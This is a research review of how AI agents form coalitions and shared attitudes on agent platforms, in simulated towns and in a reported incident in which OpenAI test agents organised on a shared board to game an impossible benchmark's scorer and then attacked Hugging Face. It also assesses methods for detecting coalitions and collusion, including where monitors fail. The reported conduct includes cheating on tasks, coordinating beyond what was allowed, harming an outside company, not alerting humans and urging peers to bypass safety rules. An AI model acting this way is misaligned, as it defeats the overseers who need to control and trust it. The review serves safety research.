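| Do agents become more like the posts they comment on? | Their own posts before and after the comment | About the same as for a random post from that day |

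For the second test, they took a batch of an agent's posts, for example ten, and found the averages of the top 30% and bottom 30% by votes. They then calculated

$$NP=\big[d(\text{next},\text{bottom})-d(\text{now},\text{bottom})\big]-\big[d(\text{next},\text{top})-d(\text{now},\text{top})\big]$$

where $d$ is the distance between two averages, "now" is the current batch and "next" is the following one. If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and its distance from its popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25, then $NP=0.05+0.05=0.10$. The actual scores centred on zero.

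Li and colleagues also found that the average post hardly changed from day to day, although individual posts remained very different from one another. The most influential agents changed daily. When the researchers posted questions about who the influential users were, the agents that replied did not agree, and some named users or posts that did not exist.

### Can both analyses be right?

A platform can look like a human forum even if its members have no lasting effect on one another. For example, if a feed puts the post with the most votes first, a hundred agents might each comment on it and then return to their usual topics. That post would have a hundred comments and the others none, even though no agent had changed. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that the human-like patterns on Moltbook arise because agents follow majorities and prefer popular content, but the site's feed can also rank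 posts by score, which would favour popular posts whatever the agents preferred.

Agents may also copy what they see without retaining it. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that used a public wiki. Simple copying rules reproduced how agents gathered on pages, how they built their names, and how each page was consistent within itself but different from the others. The agents existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so these patterns did not depend on lasting changes in any of them. This copying is a form of influence, but the tests that Li and colleagues used would barely detect it.

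The disagreement affects what each group concludes about danger. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach everyone through its best-connected agents. Their warning is based on an epidemic model in which agents pass on what reaches them. If reading a post does not change what an agent writes, many agents can read misinformation from a well-connected agent without spreading it.

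But Li and colleagues' negative result is also less general than it sounds. Their third test uses an example window of 20 posts before and 20 after a comment, while Feng and colleagues report an average of seven posts per agent over the first month. The test therefore mostly covers very prolific agents, which Li and colleagues found changed least. The test also doesn't measure changes in agents' comments, which were much more common than their posts. The paper appeared in February, so it can't rule out slower changes like those on Chirper.

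The average could also be zero if agents formed coalitions. If two groups each moved towards their own view, some agents would move away from the platform's average and others towards it. Li and colleagues partly address this by measuring how similar each post was to its ten nearest neighbours in content. The similarity stopped rising after the first three days, which is evidence against groups becoming increasingly uniform. But this measure does not show whether the agents that wrote similar posts were in contact.

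### Do submolts have their own norms?

Feng and colleagues describe more social behavior, based on a month of data covering 148,000 agents. They found recurring kinds of posts in 130 of 189 submolts, which they interpret as community norms. They also report that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that their posts then differed more from their public descriptions.

The evidence for a response to popularity is weak. Feng and colleagues took it as a sign that votes encouraged an agent if more than half of its posts came after its most popular one. But Moltbook's active population was largest around launch, so posts from that period had the best chance of becoming popular, and most of an agent's posts would then come later anyway. Agents also matched their descriptions less from day to day, so a further decline after a popular post may not be a response to votes.

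Messages for creating and trading a token called mbc-20, which were not about shared values, made up 57% of all posts in the data and 96% of those on 9 February. They provide a good test of how agents react to an intrusion. Of 886 posts that discussed the messages in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, 305 complained about them. Complaints also appeared in half of the submolts that discussed the messages without receiving any. Agents across the platform therefore seem to have shared a dislike of spam, but this attitude does not distinguish a group from outsiders.

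### Harmful posts and their authors

*Form Without Function* (2026) classifies 27.6% of Moltbook's posts and comments, about 688,000 items, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Toxic content was most common in politics, malicious content in economics and manipulative content in discussions of identity. An earlier study by Jiang and colleagues found that 27% of 44,000 posts were harmful, according to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*.

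Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful items, and *Form Without Function* concludes that harm is highly concentrated. But if those items were removed, about 23% of the remaining items would still be harmful. The ten accounts mostly wrote comments that had little to do with the posts above them, which looks more like automated spam than a group defending a view.

The same ten accounts received 368 upvotes for every downvote, which *Form Without Function* takes as a sign that votes don't reliably penalise harmful behaviour. The ratio is not evidence that other agents approved of the harm, because these accounts were treated much like everyone else. In De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's main sample, only 0.31% of votes were downvotes, or about 320 upvotes for each downvote.

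Some harmful content had an ideological theme. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research that found agents using talk of "liberation" to encourage others to bypass their safety rules. Researchers could use such posts to look for a harmful shared ideology by checking whether agents that replied approvingly later broke the rules, and whether they still supported the idea in unrelated conversations.

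### Which of the four claims do the platforms support?

The evidence is strongest for clustering, especially on Chirper, where agents followed others whose posts resembled their own. Moltbook's network is also far from random, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), but much of the difference is due to unequal attention, with the top 10% of agents receiving nearly half of all interactions. Feng and colleagues found that 86% of agents took part in only one submolt, but this may overstate clustering because an agent that posts once can't take part in more than one. Interaction was also mostly one-way, and only 2.9% of the pairs that interacted had commented on each other's posts.

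The evidence for shared attitudes is much weaker. The studies inferred them from public posts, but posts may be similar because of a common subject, a template or an owner's instructions. Harmful posts were common on Moltbook, but no study connected them to attitudes held only by members of a particular group.

Some accounts acted together. Ning Li found four that wrote 32% of all comments in the sample, posting less than a second apart until the platform intervened. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity and two dedicated spam campaigns, and *The Moltbook Files* mentions reports of coordinated groups of agents stealing the keys that control accounts. In each case, a single person may have been running all the accounts. Grouping accounts by owner would help test this. If agents with different owners still coordinated, the case that the agents had formed the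 coalition themselves would be stronger.

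## Case reports of agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test organised themselves, although no human had asked them to cooperate and the company had meant to keep each one isolated. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the group formed. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

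### How the agents found one another

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task without knowing it. Some began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents at work in a software repository that all the agents shared.

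Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part.

Other agents had started a similar message board about five hours earlier, but the founder of the main board didn't know about it. OpenAI had erased an even older board on 6 July when it replaced the repository. The agents launched after that had no memory of the old board, yet they soon built new boards. Their readiness to organise must therefore have come from something they shared from the start, such as their model, their training or their situation. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

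### Teams, roles and rules

Some agents teamed up with others that had exactly the same task, because anything one of them learned was useful to the rest. About ten hours after the main board began, a newcomer with the founder's task and a much larger budget asked for the founder's notes, which the founder sent so that the newcomer could take over the founder's research.

The newcomer became the group's main coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Most of this work went beyond any single task, because the agents were looking for a general way to get a passing score on impossible tasks.

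Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the others information. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and each shared item could have an "owner". In one team, the owner of a file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate hesitated to replace the file, looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its peers about 40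 seconds to veto a risky plan.

Wijk and colleagues traced how one convention spread. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later a second agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and asked its peers to use its mailbox. A third then copied the format from another agent's mailbox. Unlike agents in the naming game, these agents invented the convention themselves.

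### Who joined the attack, and who refused

The attack began on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. The other 200 or so of the 700 attackers had arrived more recently, and agents that arrived during the attack joined very quickly.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept exploring them. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed this was the one whose discoveries had made the attack possible.

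No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others raised their concerns with the board instead.

The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

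| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues infer that the group's main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers their tasks required, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. This shared belief, which gave the group much of its purpose, came from the paper describing ExploitGym. It was false, because OpenAI ran no such check.

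The labels are less certain than the message counts. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and for most of their analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have made those agents seem more coordinated than they were.

### A shared ideology or a shared task?

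Some of the agents' behaviour looks ideological. They wrote about "the collective", treated the board as an authority and gave up chances to complete their own tasks. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer, so they thought they were giving up little. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting it, because it judged the danger to its task too great.

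The main coordinator also seemed to lose interest in the attack once its helpers found nothing useful for its goal. The late arrivals joined too quickly to have absorbed much of an outlook from the group. The coalition therefore seems to have been held together more by a shared task than by ideology.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain why the agents helped each other. The investigators saw little explicit trading of favours, and they didn't notice agents pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the general work to others. Training could be part of the explanation. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator was an important reason they deferred to other agents.

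Researchers could use the logs to help separate these explanations. If an agent wrote about cheating and about helping other agents in the same way before and after it first read the board, it probably already had those attitudes when it arrived. Researchers could also compare the group with agents that had the same model and an impossible task but never found the board. Similar attitudes in both would suggest that the model or the task produced them. Members with a good chance of completing their own tasks would be the most revealing, because they had something to lose by helping the group.

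The logs probably can't show whether the attitudes extended beyond the test, because the agents were all doing similar work. To find out, someone would have to question the agents about unrelated subjects, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model, and the investigators could never query it.

### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

The agents in Emergence AI's simulations began with a town hall and a constitution, unlike those on the message board, which had to invent their own rules. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. They compared four towns, each run on a different model, with a fifth that mixed all four. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026) describes in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* as an enterprise AI startup. They ran each set-up several times but give figures for only one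 run of each, which they call representative.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Theft, violence and arson | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose early, then levelled off | Most votes, about 55% in favour | 15 |
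| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose rapidly until all had died | Few votes, mostly in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | None | 0 |

The designers set the rule that a proposal needs 70% of the vote and listed engaging with proposals among the agents' civic duties in the prompt, so the agents did not create their governments from scratch. The agents did decide the content of the laws, such as a tax on inaction. The designers also used the prompt to encourage the agents to hug, kiss and flirt, and to instruct the "conflict mediator" agent to create conflict, so neither romances nor quarrels are strong evidence of spontaneous social behaviour.

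The 98% approval in the Claude world is hard to interpret. On average, fewer than six of the ten agents voted on each proposal, and all ten ran on the same underlying model. They may have persuaded one another or agreed from the start. Attempts to build voting coalitions mostly failed. Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds.

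Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed world, yet elsewhere they praise the two Claude agents there for working well despite a "high-violation majority". In fact, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in that world and the third committed three, so the backbone model alone doesn't explain the pattern. Grok agents may also have broken fewer rules because they had fewer aggressive neighbours to retaliate against.

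The evidence that Claude agents drifted is weaker still. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that they stayed honest in the Claude world but behaved differently in the mixed one. The change in rule-breaking consists of three offences by one agent, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Confirmed deception, however, was less common in the mixed world. In the Claude world, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits. At the same rate per agent, the two Claude agents in the mixed world would have had about four confirmed deceptions, but they had none.

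There is little evidence that agents in the mixed world formed groups by model. Akkil and colleagues describe the two Claude agents there as a self-organised research programme, based partly on a blog post in which one of them cited four earlier papers by agents, only one of which was by the other Claude agent. The company has released the voting records, so researchers could check whether agents on the same model voted together, as agents with the same label did in the experiments on visible labels. With only two or three agents per model, one run would not settle the question.

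### What a single case can establish

The Hugging Face incident is a single case, but it is well documented and shows that agents with separate tasks can find one another, divide up work and harm an outside company without anyone organising them. Developers can no longer rule this out just because their agents were never meant to communicate.

A case is much weaker evidence of how often such groups form. The 1,200 agents on the board read one another's messages, so they count as one observation rather than 1,200 independent ones. If a developer had run ten similar tests and a group like this had formed in one of them, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

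The conditions were also unusual because the models were running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards. Unplanned cooperation has also occurred among agents running on another company's model. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across separate runs.

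A single case is also weak evidence about causes. The OpenAI agents had impossible tasks, a shared repository, large budgets and training in cooperation, all at once. To find out which of these mattered, researchers would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the test, which is difficult now that the main model is out of use. They would also have to trace the behaviour back through the model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

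Investigators' understanding of even basic facts about a case can change as more records become available. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the main coordinator. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way at the time.

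## How coalitions and shared attitudes can be detected

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the Hugging Face group after the attack, but to notice a coalition while it is still forming, an operator needs a measurement that a program can repeat every few rounds. Operators can detect a group from either message logs or the models' internal states. They have to examine what the members say in public and in private, and what they choose, to learn whether they share an attitude.

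### From a message log to a faction score

The faction scores described earlier come from a procedure that Del Giudice and colleagues apply to the log of each game. It uses two facts about every agent in every round: its decision, such as a vote, and the peers it sent that decision to. From these, the program builds an agreement graph with an arrow from each agent to every peer it contacted. If agent $i$ sent its decision to agent $j$ in $n_{ij}$ rounds, and $j$ made the same decision one round later in $a_{ij}$ of those cases, the arrow has the weight

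$$w_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{n_{ij}}$$

To measure homophily, the program divides the average weight of pairs with the same label by the average weight of pairs with different labels. Pairs that never had contact count as zero.

Suppose agents A, B and C have a teal label and D, E and F have a coral one. In each of ten rounds, every agent writes to two others. Over the ten rounds, each agent sends eight messages to each of the two agents that share its label and four to one agent with the other label (the cross-label pairs are A and D, B and E, and C and F). Recipients match six of every eight messages from agents with their own label and one of every four from agents with the other label.

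| Pairs | Number of arrows possible | Arrows present | Weight of each | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 12 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Different labels | 18 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The ratio is 0.75/0.083, or 9. Agreement accounts for a factor of three, since 0.75 is three times 0.25. The other factor of three comes from agents contacting only a third of the possible peers on the other side. The ratio therefore combines peer selection with agreement, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart should report each separately. With true family names, average ratios in the real games ranged from 1.65 to 2.46 in the leader election and from 2.98 to 4.72 in Exclusion.

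### Communities, labels and shuffles

A group can have a high ratio without splitting, so the program also looks for communities, this time ignoring the labels. It adds up the matches between each pair in both directions, which gives 12 for every same-label pair in the example and 2 for each of the three pairs that wrote across. The Louvain method then starts with every agent in a community of its own. It moves agents one at a time to whichever neighbouring community most improves a score called modularity, merges each community into a single point, and repeats. Modularity is

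$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{k_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $m$ is the total weight of all links, $L_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$, and $k_c$ is the sum of its members' link weights. In the example $m=78$, and each colour has $L_c=36$ and $k_c=78$. Dividing the agents by colour gives $Q=2(36/78-1/4)=0.42$, while a single community of six gives 0.

Adjusted mutual information then scores how well the communities match the labels:

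$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing an agent's community helps predict its label. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is its average for random groupings of the same sizes, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two groupings, which are higher when the agents are divided more evenly. The two groupings of the six agents score 1. If Louvain had put F with the teal agents, the score would have dropped to about 0.36, so one misplaced agent makes a large difference in a small group.

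The last step is the permutation test described at the start of the report, with 1,000 shuffles of the labels. There are 20 ways to assign three teal and three coral labels. Two of them, the original and the one with the colors swapped, give a ratio of 9, and all the others give less than 1. About 10% of shuffles therefore match the real labels' ratio, so even this clean split has a p-value of 0.1. With nine agents in three families of three, only one shuffle in 280 would reproduce the real division.

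Del Giudice and colleagues pool 50 runs to compensate for small groups. One of their tests combines the runs' p-values, so three runs with p-values of 0.1 would give a combined value of about 0.03. Another tests whether the ratio tends to exceed 1, and two more test whether the AMI tends to exceed 0. They call a setting factional only if it passes all four tests after a correction for multiple testing. An operator watching a single run has much less evidence, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that case.

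The procedure also finds only factions that follow the label the analyst tests. In one set of Exclusion games with shuffled colours, the communities scored 0.95 against the colours and −0.05 against the agents' true model families. An analyst who had tested only the true families would have concluded there were no factions.

### When nobody knows the labels

The Louvain method needs no labels, but it usually finds some communities even in random contacts. An analyst can't use these communities as labels to compute the ratio on the same log, because the method selects for dense internal links. For a fair test, the analyst could find the communities in the first half of the log and apply the shuffle test to the second half. Alternatively, the analyst could shuffle the recipients in each round many times and see how often Louvain reaches an equally high modularity.

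If a split passes, the analyst can compare it with what the operator knows about the agents, such as their underlying models, prompts, owners, tasks and the documents they read. A match may suggest a common cause, such as a report that only the agents on one side had read.

### Splitting agents by their internal states

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for coalitions in hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. They aim to detect groups that behaviour doesn't yet reveal, and to ignore agents that merely behave alike.

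They record the hidden states of all agents on many occasions and estimate the mutual information between each pair, meaning how much one agent's hidden state reveals about the other's. The results form a matrix $M$. Suppose four agents have a mutual information of 0.8 within the pairs A–B and C–D and 0.1 between any two agents from different pairs:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.8&0&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0&0.8\\0.1&0.1&0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

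The method looks for the division that cuts the least dependence relative to how strongly each side is connected. This rule discourages it from simply removing one weakly connected agent. Checking every division would take too long in a large population, so the method uses a shortcut, the normalized Laplacian:

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}MD^{-1/2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $M$. In the example every row sums to 1, so $L$ is $I-M$. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, assigns each agent a number, and agents whose numbers have the same sign are placed in the same group. The vector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), so A and B form one group and C and D form the other.

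The six pairs have a total mutual information of 2.0, and 0.4 of it (20%) crosses the cut. Pairs within the two groups average 0.8 and pairs across them average 0.1, a ratio of 8 to 1.

If all six pairs had the same mutual information, the ratio would be 1 for any division of the agents, and 67% of the dependence would cross any split into two pairs. The last three eigenvalues would also be equal, so there would be no unique Fiedler vector. A program would still return a split, but it would be arbitrary, so the ratio matters as much as the list of members.

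Like Louvain, the method needs no labels. To find more than two groups, it splits each side again. It can stop when a side becomes too small, the ratio falls below a chosen threshold, or the split changes from one sample to the next.

### What the tests of the spectral method measured

Berg and colleagues first trained twelve small networks to choose among four actions. The networks formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Agents earned more when they chose the same action as their group and their partner. The first split kept every group whole in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups partway through training, the average reward dipped and then recovered, and the splits matched the new groups in all five runs.

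These agents exchanged no messages. Each received one target shared by its whole group and another shared only with its partner. Hidden states computed from the same target will be related even if the agents have no effect on one another. Measuring untrained networks with the same inputs would show how much of the pattern comes from the targets alone, but the paper reports no such test.

As a negative control, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents separately. Agents in the same group learned to imitate the same fixed rule, and then chose the same action 98.4% of the time. Clustering the agents by behaviour recovered the three groups perfectly, although nothing connected the members. The method found no group in the hidden states when each agent received its own random input (the ratio was 1.01), but the false groups appeared there too when all the agents received the same input.

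The researchers conclude that their method detects genuine coupling between agents, but the control with separate inputs doesn't show that the method can distinguish a coalition from shared inputs. The control's result was guaranteed because, after training, the hidden state of such a network depends only on its input. Agents with unrelated inputs and no messages therefore have unrelated hidden states, whatever they learned. Even the agents from the successful tests would have appeared unconnected under these conditions. The control is still good evidence that shared inputs can imitate a coalition.

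### Four names in one prompt

Berg and colleagues ran the language-model test on a single very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than on several agents. They gave it short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden states at the four names as if they belonged to four agents. Each condition used five sets of 200 texts.

| What the texts described | Result of the split | Within-to-across ratio |
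|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | Matched the teams in 5 of 5 sets | 1.09 |
| One team of four | Matched the two-team division in 1 of 5 sets, about chance | 1.00 |
| Two pairs working together, no team names | Matched the pairs in 5 of 5 sets | 1.08 |
| Team names that contradicted who worked together | Followed the names in 5 of 5 sets | 1.15 |
| One pair working together, two people working alone | Separated the pair from the other two in 5 of 5 sets | 1.19 |

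The splits were very consistent, although the ratios were far below the 8 in the example above. The results suggest that a model tracks who belongs with whom in a text, and that an explicit team name outweighs a description of who works together. This fits the factions that formed around visible labels. However, a model's representation of a team in a story differs from a coalition between running agents, and the researchers describe this experiment as a bridge to the multi-agent case.

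In the last row, the split placed the two people who worked alone on the same side, and the paper counts this as correct. Their only connection was that the text described them in the same way, so an operator who read every side of a split as a coalition would have reported one that didn't exist.

### Common causes

Agents in a real system nearly always share instructions, files or messages. As with Ian and Joey, these common causes can look like influence between agents, both in hidden states and in an agreement graph.

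Detectors for secret collusion have the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that detectors based on models' internal states mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, rather than that it had decided to. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that detectors trained on instructed collusion generalized only partly to collusion that emerged without an instruction.

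Intervening is the best way to find out why the behavior of two suspected allies is dependent. An operator could rerun a task with the same models, prompts and documents, but replace the messages between the two agents with messages from unrelated runs. Any dependence that remained would come from a common cause, while any that disappeared would have come from the messages.

### Asking agents what they think

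Members of a real coalition may share nothing beyond a task, so their attitudes have to be measured separately. The easiest way is to have a language model classify the stance of each public message. The experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which three agents pushed a false answer on seven others, suggests how much this misses. Agents that privately held the false answer publicly endorsed it in only 34.3% of turns. False alarms were rare, since agents that privately held the true answer endorsed the false one in 2.3% of turns.

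With those rates, a flag's reliability depends on how common the view is. About half the private answers in the experiment were false, so more than nine in ten flagged turns came from an agent that held the false answer. If only 5% of agents held it and the rates stayed the same, more than half the flags would be wrong.

Public statements can also exaggerate agreement. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of the agents a private belief opposed to a policy and told them to share their thoughts while fitting in. Public conformity was between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. The instruction to fit in probably accounts for much of this, but the result shows that a transcript can suggest a shared attitude that most of the group was set up to reject.

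Asking agents in private avoids both errors if the question asks for the agent's own view. Huang and colleagues first told agents to draw on both their own knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have reported what the group thought. When the researchers asked for the agent's own view instead, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. But in 13.7% of cases, an agent said the group had settled on the false answer while holding the true one itself. Researchers should therefore ask for both the agent's own view and the group's answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses fewer queries by having each agent write a private and a public answer in the same reply, but placing the two side by side may prompt the model to make them differ.

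The classifier also makes errors. Huang and colleagues had a second language model relabel 200 private answers, and it agreed with the first on 87.5% of them. Correcting for the disagreements lowered the final share of false answers only slightly, from 60.5% to 57.8%. Errors matter more when a claim covers every member of a group. If each label has an 87.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, five members who all hold a view will all be labeled correctly about half the time. The researchers report no similar relabeling of public stances, which they consider harder to label.

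### How much do answers change without peers?

Repeated questionnaires also need a control group, because models often change their answers when asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents and kept the questions on which the agents disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing their peers' answers, and 47% after seeing them.

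More than half of the changes in that 47% came from agents that also changed their answer to the same question when they reconsidered alone. Only 39% met the study's definition of conformity, which requires an agent to keep its answer when alone and to adopt a peer's answer after seeing it. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed all 47% to influence. The rate of change without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so each model needs its own control.

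An agent's stated loyalty to its group may also differ from how it acts when it has something to lose. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had them share points. Among the models that responded to group labels, the label alone produced a typical gap of about 6 points out of 10 in favour of the agent's own group when agents lost nothing by giving. The gap fell to about 2 when they could keep the points instead. In another test, a rival group excluded and robbed the agent's group. No GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agent said it would leave its group, but all of them gave up three points out of ten to leave when they had the chance. A questionnaire can therefore overstate loyalty to a group if agents give up nothing by answering, so it is useful to also test them with choices that require a sacrifice.

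Some researchers try to read an agent's view from its internal states instead of its answers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. In three of four models, agents that gave in still represented the original country, Spain, more strongly than an unrelated one. This suggests that stated agreement can overstate real agreement, but a model can work out the country from the question alone, and Ni and Zou avoid calling the representation a belief. An earlier attempt to read the answer itself failed. When the researchers ordered agents to report a particular letter, their method ranked the agent's own choice first in none of 1,000 cases.

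### Does the attitude outlast the group?

A shared ideology should persist when members leave the group. In Chen's experiments, the program moved agents to a new group and had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old group's label and one with the new group's. Agents on 14 of 15 models favoured the stranger with the new label, and some models did so while still saying they belonged to the old group. Agents had rarely accepted a free offer to change groups, which could be mistaken for loyalty.

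The persistence of an attitude can also be misleading. After two members of an agent's own group had targeted it for five rounds, the agent's stated attachment to the group turned negative. For GPT-4.1, it was still about as negative after fifteen uneventful rounds. But the prompt still contained the record of the mistreatment, so the agent didn't need to retain anything between rounds.

Another control in the same study tested whether agents favoured their group or particular members of it. When Chen hid the group labels, agents continued to favour members of their own group, which earlier work had interpreted as lasting group bias. When Chen also renamed those members, the favouritism disappeared in 14 of 15 models, because the agents had been favouring individuals they remembered.

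Unlike people, agents can be copied, so a researcher can find out where an attitude is stored. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), moving one agent's memory into another shifted the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and moving the persona instead had almost as large an effect. To test a suspected ideology, a researcher could give one copy of a member an unrelated task, wipe the memory of another copy, and load the member's memory into an agent that never met the group. The view came from the model or its prompt if the wiped copy still holds it, while a newcomer adopting it would show that the memory is enough to transmit it.

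### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | What it falsely flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement graph with labels | Contacts, decisions and a label to test | Groups that follow another label, or that communicate outside the log | Agents that decide alike for a common reason |
| Communities without labels | A log long enough to test one part against another | Short-lived groups | Chance clusters, and agents that share a task |
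| Split by hidden states | Access to the models' internals and many samples | Agents on closed models, and dependence that no single pair reveals | Agents with shared prompts or inputs |
| Stance of public messages | A transcript and a classifier | Views that agents don't voice | Agents that go along in public |
| Repeated private questions | The ability to query each agent, and a control without peers | Attitudes that the questions don't cover | Unstable answers, and reports of what the group thinks |
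| Separation and memory transfer | The ability to copy and edit agents | Attitudes that appear only among allies | Views that come from the model or prompt |

None of these methods shows that a group acts on its attitudes. To test this, *Colosseum* (2026) compares the collusion that agents are prompted to engage in with the collusion measurable in their behaviour. Agents may collude without being told to, or plan to collude and then barely act on the plan.

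A program can analyse message logs continuously, whereas private questions and memory transfers take extra runs, so operators will probably save them for groups that log analysis flags. They should also question a random sample of the other agents, because otherwise they can't estimate how many coalitions it misses.

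## Why such models are hard to calibrate against human data

To predict coalitions, an operator needs a model with realistic parameters, such as how strongly agents follow a majority or how readily they drop a contact who disagrees. Calibrating the model means setting those parameters so that its output matches observed data, and validating it means testing the calibrated model on other data. The suitable data depend on whether the model is meant to describe people or AI agents.

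### Simulating people or predicting agents

Some researchers use LLM agents as stand-ins for people, for instance to study how voters polarize, so their simulations have to match human data. Others want to know how AI agents will behave among themselves. Human data are the wrong benchmark for that work, because an agent that behaves unlike a person can still help predict how other AI agents will behave.

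Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe a simulation by Yang and colleagues (2024) of the herd effect on Reddit, in which early likes and dislikes influence later reactions. The effect was stronger among LLM agents than among humans. This difference is an error if the goal is to simulate Reddit's users, but a useful measurement for someone planning a platform for agents. Adjusting the agents until they matched people would discard that measurement.

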